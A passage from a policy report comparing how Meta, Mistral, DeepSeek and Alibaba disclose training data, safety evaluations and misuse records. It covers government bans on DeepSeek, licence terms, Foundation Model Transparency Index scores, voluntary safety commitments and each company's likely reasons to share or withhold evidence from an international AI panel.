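The two cases suggest that pressure on a developer's service is stronger the more the developer earns from that service or otherwise values it, and that the developer complies only when it would lose more by refusing. Even weak pressure can obtain a privacy notice, because providing one does the developer little harm. Disclosing training records is much riskier because they might lead to a lawsuit, and neither case shows that suspending an app would have been enough to obtain them.

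### Government bans on use

Many governments have stopped their staff from using DeepSeek. In 2025, Australia ordered federal bodies to find and remove all its products, and Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Japan and the Netherlands, among others, restricted its use by some or all public employees. Several US agencies and states did the same.

Most of these bans targeted the app, but some American ones go further. In August 2025, the US Energy Department's ban on DeepSeek extended to downloadable open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though agencies can request exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the notice as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek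 implementations". A software company that builds a product on downloaded DeepSeek weights could therefore lose federal customers, even if it sends DeepSeek no data or money.

The order rests on a 2018 supply-chain security law. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that a federal council reviews suppliers and recommends exclusions, and that DHS can act on these recommendations for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. DHS issued its DeepSeek order in July but did not disclose it until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026).

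Such bans reduce sales, but they give DeepSeek little reason to share evidence. A ban gives a company a reason to answer questions only if the answers might end the ban. The 2025 bans mainly reflected fears that the Chinese government could obtain users' data, and DeepSeek would still be based in China whatever its test results were. The bans may even raise N, the political damage at home, by making cooperation with foreigners look like a concession. China reacted angrily to the DHS order, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

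Open weights also let a government use a model while rejecting the developer's own service. In early 2025, India's finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, but India's technology minister said the country could host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks. Local hosting would keep users' data in India, but the government would then have much less need to negotiate with DeepSeek.

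It is hard to tell how much the restrictions hurt DeepSeek. Downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to CAISI. But that figure covers only one platform, and downloads might have grown faster without the restrictions. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in several African countries, while its use in Europe and North America stayed low.

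Christakis and Raj attribute the low Western share partly to regulation, though competition from ChatGPT and other established services is another plausible reason. Either way, DeepSeek can find plenty of users in countries that have not restricted it.

### Whether hosts could demand evidence before listing a model

Companies that distribute models might get developers to share evidence, which governments have struggled to do. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta offered the model's weights through Hugging Face and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If these four companies refused to list a model until its developer answered questions about safety tests, a developer that wanted wide adoption would have a reason to answer.

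Hosts would need to question only a short list of developers to cover much of the use that concerns a panel. Hugging Face carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded that July were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Hosts could also ask before a release, when the developer still has something to lose.

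Hosts sometimes refuse models. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. But it did so because of what the model produced, and copies remained available elsewhere. Hosts can also run their own tests instead of asking the developer. Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its cloud catalogue in January 2025 after its own safety tests, even though it barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app.

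Copies of a model on other sites, known as mirrors, limit what a host could achieve by demanding evidence from the developer. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone repost a model, so the host would have to refuse every copy and modified version as well as the developer's own upload. Users could also turn to ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese platform, or to a foreign cloud. Alibaba could list its own models on both ModelScope and its cloud whatever American hosts decided. If only one host demanded evidence, it might lose traffic to others.

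If a host stops offering a model, determined users can still get it from an unofficial mirror. A bank that buys AI through Amazon is unlikely to do that, because it wants support and a contract. Hosts therefore have some leverage over developers that want such customers, but very little over developers whose users mostly go elsewhere or run the weights themselves. Even if a host successfully demanded non-public evidence, the developer would probably provide it in confidence, and a panel would see it only if the developer agreed.

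## How Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba compare

Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish model weights, but they depend on different customers, investors and governments. Those relationships probably affect what each company would show an international panel more than the openness of its models does.

### Meta opens models that are a step behind its best

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, so it could afford to give its models away. It published the weights of Llama 2, 3 and 4 between July 2023 and April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened.

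| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to April 2025 | Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Open, with conditions |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, with almost no conditions |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with conditions |

Meta announced Muse Spark, a closed model, on 8 April 2026 and put it straight into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its smart glasses, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops*. In August, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a PC with a single graphics card. Muse Spark Open, which is 27 times as large, followed on 15 October.

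When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it had already launched a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. A few days before the release, Meta had also introduced Muse Wonder, which Lambert places close to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

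A panel would deal with Meta as an open-weight developer for Muse Spark Open and as a closed developer for Muse Wonder.

Meta has also started to sell its models, through a paid Model API and subscription plans for Muse Code, a programming tool. Customers pay more if they want Meta to keep none of their data. Tunguz, in *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, puts the difference at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $450,000 a year for a company that processes a billion tokens a day. He interprets this as the price Meta puts on customers' data, which can improve later models. If he is right, Meta's training-data records will increasingly contain material from business customers, giving Meta another reason not to show them to anyone. Because the lower price encourages customers to let Meta keep their data, Meta should also have more logs to search for misuse.

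Meta treats open weights as a political cause as well as a product. When it released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that US companies could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it, so the risk to Meta is real. Meta therefore has as strong a reason to keep quiet about evidence that open models are unsafe as it has to publicise evidence that they are safe.

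### Mistral sells independence from foreign suppliers

Mistral sells what it calls "sovereign AI", mainly to companies and governments that want to control their own AI. Many of these customers are European. The shipping group CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder that September, and France's armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement to use its models. The US contractor Booz Allen has also praised Mistral's latest model, partly because clients with strict rules on where data is stored can run it themselves.

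That model, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres and offered a preview on 6 October 2026. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral published the weights on 29 October. Mistral has also sold closed models, including Mistral Medium 3.

Mistral has disclosed some useful safety results for Large 4, including comparisons that make it look better than competitors' models. On three public collections of harmful prompts, Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which Mistral says is the highest rate it measured for any open model. Mistral reports 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison does not cover how Large 4 behaves after someone fine-tunes it to stop refusing.

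According to KIberblick, Mistral also volunteered that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, which it had observed since the preview. It promised to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months, but people who run the weights themselves will benefit only if they install a newer version. The admission is more informative than the refusal rate, although Mistral would help a panel more by sharing the tests behind the admission.

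Mistral has been much less open about training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about the data used for the initial training or fine-tuning of that model, the predecessor of Large 4. Mistral advertises Large 4 as having "clear lineage from inception to release", but had not yet released the detailed technical report when it published the weights.

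The report could also matter legally. A model with Large 4's 52 billion active parameters crosses the EU's threshold for systemic risk when it is trained on about 32 trillion tokens, by the common estimate of training operations. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, so Mistral could well have used enough for Large 4 to cross the threshold. If so, Mistral would have to give the AI Office its evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model.

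### DeepSeek does not depend on selling its models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes DeepSeek as owned and funded by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023. He told an interviewer in 2024 that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. DeepSeek offers its chatbot for free and sells access to its models cheaply. According to KIberblick, an average task from one set of benchmarks cost $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $2.06 with Mistral Large 4.

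This funding has two opposite effects on sharing. DeepSeek needs customers less, so it can give away methods that a company dependent on sales might keep secret, and it has published the weights of its main models from V3 and R1 to V4. But a panel can put less pressure on a company that does not need to reassure buyers. In the cost model, the competitive cost K and the expected penalty P are probably both lower for DeepSeek than for Mistral.

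DeepSeek has disclosed how much its models are used, which most developers keep private. In March 2025 it reported that its models had processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens in a single day. It estimated that this cost about $87,000 and would have earned up to $562,000 if every user had paid, though most did not. DeepSeek published these totals to show how efficiently its engineers ran the models. A panel would need such totals to turn a count of abusive requests into a rate, but DeepSeek gave no such count.

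The strength of DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state is hard to measure. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and joined other business leaders in meeting President Xi Jinping the following month. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees had to hand in their passports. That June, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but did not make the evidence public.

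This suggests that officials regard DeepSeek as a national asset and would take an interest in what its staff told foreign scientists, although it doesn't prove that the government decides what the company publishes. The political cost N is therefore likely to be higher for DeepSeek than for the other three companies, even for evidence that Chinese law allows it to export.

### Alibaba's models bring customers to its cloud

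Alibaba is mainly an online retailer, but it also runs China's largest cloud business. In the year to March 2025, the cloud division brought in about 118 billion yuan of the group's 996 billion yuan in revenue. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Alibaba has a more direct commercial reason to release open models than Meta or DeepSeek does, because it sells the computing power needed to run them. A company that builds a product on Qwen may rent computers from Alibaba's cloud business, which can also charge for storage and other services. Alibaba loses little if some users run Qwen elsewhere, and it can earn money by hosting DeepSeek's models too.

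Alibaba has often preferred to sell access to its most capable models rather than release their weights. In 2025 it kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while releasing smaller models in the same families. This may have changed, since a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg in August 2026 listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models. If Alibaba now releases the weights of its Max models too, outsiders can test the models they previously knew least about.

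Alibaba, unlike DeepSeek, has shares traded in New York. It has to publish audited accounts and keep foreign investors informed, so it already has staff who prepare disclosures for people outside China. The listing also gives it something to lose, because shareholders can sue in American courts if the company misleads them. A record showing that it copied Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, would hurt it more than it would hurt a private company with few assets abroad.

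### What the licences allow

The four companies' licences have diverged. Apache and MIT licences let anyone use a model commercially, while Meta and Mistral now want some businesses to ask permission first.

| Model | Licence | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 Community License | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
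| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Companies that deploy the model and make more than $20 million a month |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell hosted access to models |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Nobody |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The $20 million figure comes from Lambert's summary of the licence, where the threshold applies to a company's total revenue. A threshold on hosting income alone would cover far fewer companies. Users must also display the words "Built with Muse" and accept a list of forbidden uses. Lambert expects many of them to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

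Mistral's new licence has no revenue threshold. KIberblick explains that any company in the business of hosting models for others, however small, needs an agreement with Mistral. Companies can still run Large 4 internally, or build it into a product, without asking. The licence is vague about products that let customers write almost any prompt.

These terms probably disqualify both models from the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, because conditions based on revenue or hosting resemble the user limit that rules out Llama. Kitson's article presents Muse Spark Open as a way for Meta to benefit from the exemption. That is plausible for Muse Glimmer, but doubtful for the larger model.

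The same terms could make misuse easier to detect. Large 4 needs about eight of Nvidia's most advanced processors, so many customers will use a host instead of their own machines, and the host must have a contract with Mistral. Mistral could require hosts to report how many accounts they close for abuse, and Meta could ask the same of large companies that host Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no such contracts for models under the MIT or Apache licence. Meta's contracts would still miss people who run Muse Spark Open on their own machines, which Meta advertises is possible with two Apple desktop computers.

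### What happened when researchers asked for information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available comparison of what these companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions have produced it since 2023, and the latest known edition appeared in December 2025. It scores companies on 100 questions about how they built a model, what they know about it and what happens after release, with one point for each adequate public answer.

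The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could object before the scores became final.

The table shows the topics closest to the evidence a panel would want, with OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. Each percentage is the share of questions on which a company disclosed enough information.

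| Subject | Meta | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scored | Llama 4 | Medium 3 | R1 | Qwen3 | o3 | Claude 4 |
| How it acquired training data | 33% | 0% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 25% |
| Size and contents of the data | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks and tests for them | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
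| Usage data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Monitoring after release | 29% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 71% | 57% |
| Total score out of 100 | 31 | 18 | 32 | 26 | 35 | 46 |

The three companies scored for open-weight models did slightly better than OpenAI and Anthropic at disclosing the size and contents of their training data, because they said how much they had used. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far more about risks, safeguards and use. This fits the cost model fairly well. A developer that keeps its weights private can present its tests and monitoring as reasons to trust it, while one that publishes its weights gets less credit for safeguards that users can remove.

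Meta's total on the index fell from 60 in 2024 to 31, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025). The index's paper gives Meta 28 in one passage, but only 31 fits its published average. Part of the drop reflects a harder test, since only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. But every company faced the harder test, and IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both improved. Among the other companies whose scores fell, OpenAI lost 14 points and the rest lost fewer than ten.

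The index also shows how the four companies respond to requests from people who, like an international panel, have no legal power over them. Meta submitted reports in both 2024 and 2025. Mistral submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba submitted one when the index first covered them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies asked in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

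Asking still had an effect on companies that engaged. After seeing their first scores, companies corrected or added to an average of 19 answers and gained nearly ten points. In 2024, they had published new information on about 17 questions each. Specific questions, a published score and a chance to reply seem to draw out information that a general appeal for transparency would not. A panel could copy this method, although public scores might put off companies that expect to do badly.

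### Whether open companies are more transparent

The five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 points on the index, compared with about 35 for the eight with closed ones. Two high scores raised the open group's average: IBM's 95 and the 66 of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. The other three, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged just under 30, below the closed group.

The result also depends on how the researchers classified Mistral. They counted it as a closed developer because the model they scored, Medium 3, was closed, even though Mistral had released many open models. Moving it to the open group would cut the gap between the groups from 15 points to about seven. With so few companies, neither figure is strong evidence of the effect of openness itself.

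A company's business model may matter more. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying and may be liable for what it does. Mistral is an exception, because it has many business customers but scored lower than Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It may answer customers' questions privately, under contract, which would not raise its score because the index counts only public information. If so, Mistral may already have documents that it could show a panel with little extra work.

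DeepSeek and Alibaba received the same mark on 88 of the 100 questions. This suggests that shared conditions in China matter, because the two companies have very different owners and businesses. The similarity may also reflect the index's limits. The researchers had a Chinese speaker repeat the searches, but they acknowledge that some questions assume American or Western practices.

The scores describe models from 2025, and some disclosures have improved since. For example, Meta reported much more about risk for its Muse models than for Llama 4. Disclosure of training data has changed less. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data description that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

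### Promises made in Seoul and in China

Meta and Mistral were among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them, but joined a separate set of commitments that the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing, announced that December with 17 signatories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed both.

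The two texts both cover testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and being more open about risks. The Seoul text is more specific: its signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below its threshold. Under the Chinese commitments, companies should set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and study the risks of advanced AI, but there is no equivalent promise to publish thresholds.

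In one of the Seoul promises, companies agreed that, where appropriate, they would give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that they could not publish. An international panel could ask Meta and Mistral to treat it as a trusted actor, but the wording leaves that decision to the companies and imposes no penalty for refusing.

Meta published its framework just before the Paris summit but released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against it. Mistral had no framework ready for Paris, and the index found later that year that the company still disclosed no risk thresholds. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice and so accepted a similar duty for any systemic-risk model, but this time a regulator can check whether it complies.

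DeepSeek and Alibaba did not disclose thresholds either, though they had not promised to. Alibaba earned no points for describing its model's risks or built-in safeguards. DeepSeek published a safety report in *Nature* nine months after the Chinese commitments, but that was probably due more to the journal's reviewers than to the commitments.

Earlier American promises suggest that voluntary commitments give researchers a standard to hold companies to, but that someone still has to ask whether companies have met it. Many US companies told the Biden administration that they would protect their model weights from theft. Of 16 that did, 11 had published nothing about how they protected them by the end of 2024, according to research that the index's paper cites. The index's researchers then asked companies about this, and eight of the 13 companies in the index now disclose their measures, some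 because of the question.

### Dealings with panels and national institutes

Meta's review of the 2026 International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of one of the four developers helping an international panel, though it may not have involved any unpublished evidence. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed as reviewers, and the UN Panel's preliminary report used their published papers.

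National institutes have downloaded DeepSeek's models and studied them without the company's cooperation. Mistral works with governments, but perhaps only as customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that Mistral described the model's early testers only as governments and enterprises. These testers asked for more control over how long the model reasons, which would matter to a buyer but not necessarily to a safety institute.

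DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on the index's questions about monitoring after release, including one on whether the developer coordinates evaluations with government bodies. The researchers therefore found no public disclosure of such work by either company as of 2025. Both companies do, however, answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the index's paper suggests that Chinese firms may work with their government in ways the questions do not cover.

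### Likely reasons to share or withhold

The reasons in the table below are inferences from each company's business, legal position and past disclosures. The companies have not stated these reasons themselves, and several may apply at once.

Mistral has perhaps the best reasons to share internal evaluations, because it will have to prepare many of them for the AI Office if Large 4 counts as a systemic risk, and its customers value reassurance. Meta and Alibaba have the most to offer on misuse, because Meta's apps reach billions of people and Alibaba's cloud runs models from several developers. Training data is the hardest evidence to obtain from any of the four. DeepSeek's record might be the most valuable to a panel studying how cheaply a company can build an advanced model, but DeepSeek also has some of the strongest reasons to keep it private.

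| Company | Evidence | Likeliest reason to share | Likeliest reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Training data | Court files already reveal part of it | More copyright claims, with a trial due in 2027 |
| Meta | Internal evaluations | Support for its campaign for open models | Lawsuits if the results show that it accepted a known risk |
| Meta | Misuse records | Evidence that serious misuse is rare | New restrictions on open weights |
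| Mistral | Training data | Proof of the "clear lineage" it advertises | Copyright claims and the value of its data mixture |
| Mistral | Internal evaluations | Reassurance for governments and companies that buy its models | Lost sales if tests show that Large 4 helps attackers |
| Mistral | Misuse records | It already compiles anonymous statistics on abuse reports | Customers expect confidentiality |
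| DeepSeek | Training data | A chance to rebut claims that it copied American models | The record might support those claims |
| DeepSeek | Internal evaluations | Scientific recognition, as with its paper in *Nature* | Displeasure in Beijing |
| DeepSeek | Misuse records | Better relations with foreign regulators | Chinese limits on exporting personal data |
| Alibaba | Training data | Reassurance for foreign cloud customers | Anthropic's accusations and possible shareholder lawsuits |
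| Alibaba | Internal evaluations | Sales to banks and other cautious businesses | Clues to how it trains the models it sells |
| Alibaba | Misuse records | Credit for policing models that other companies cannot monitor | Cloud customers' privacy and Chinese export rules |
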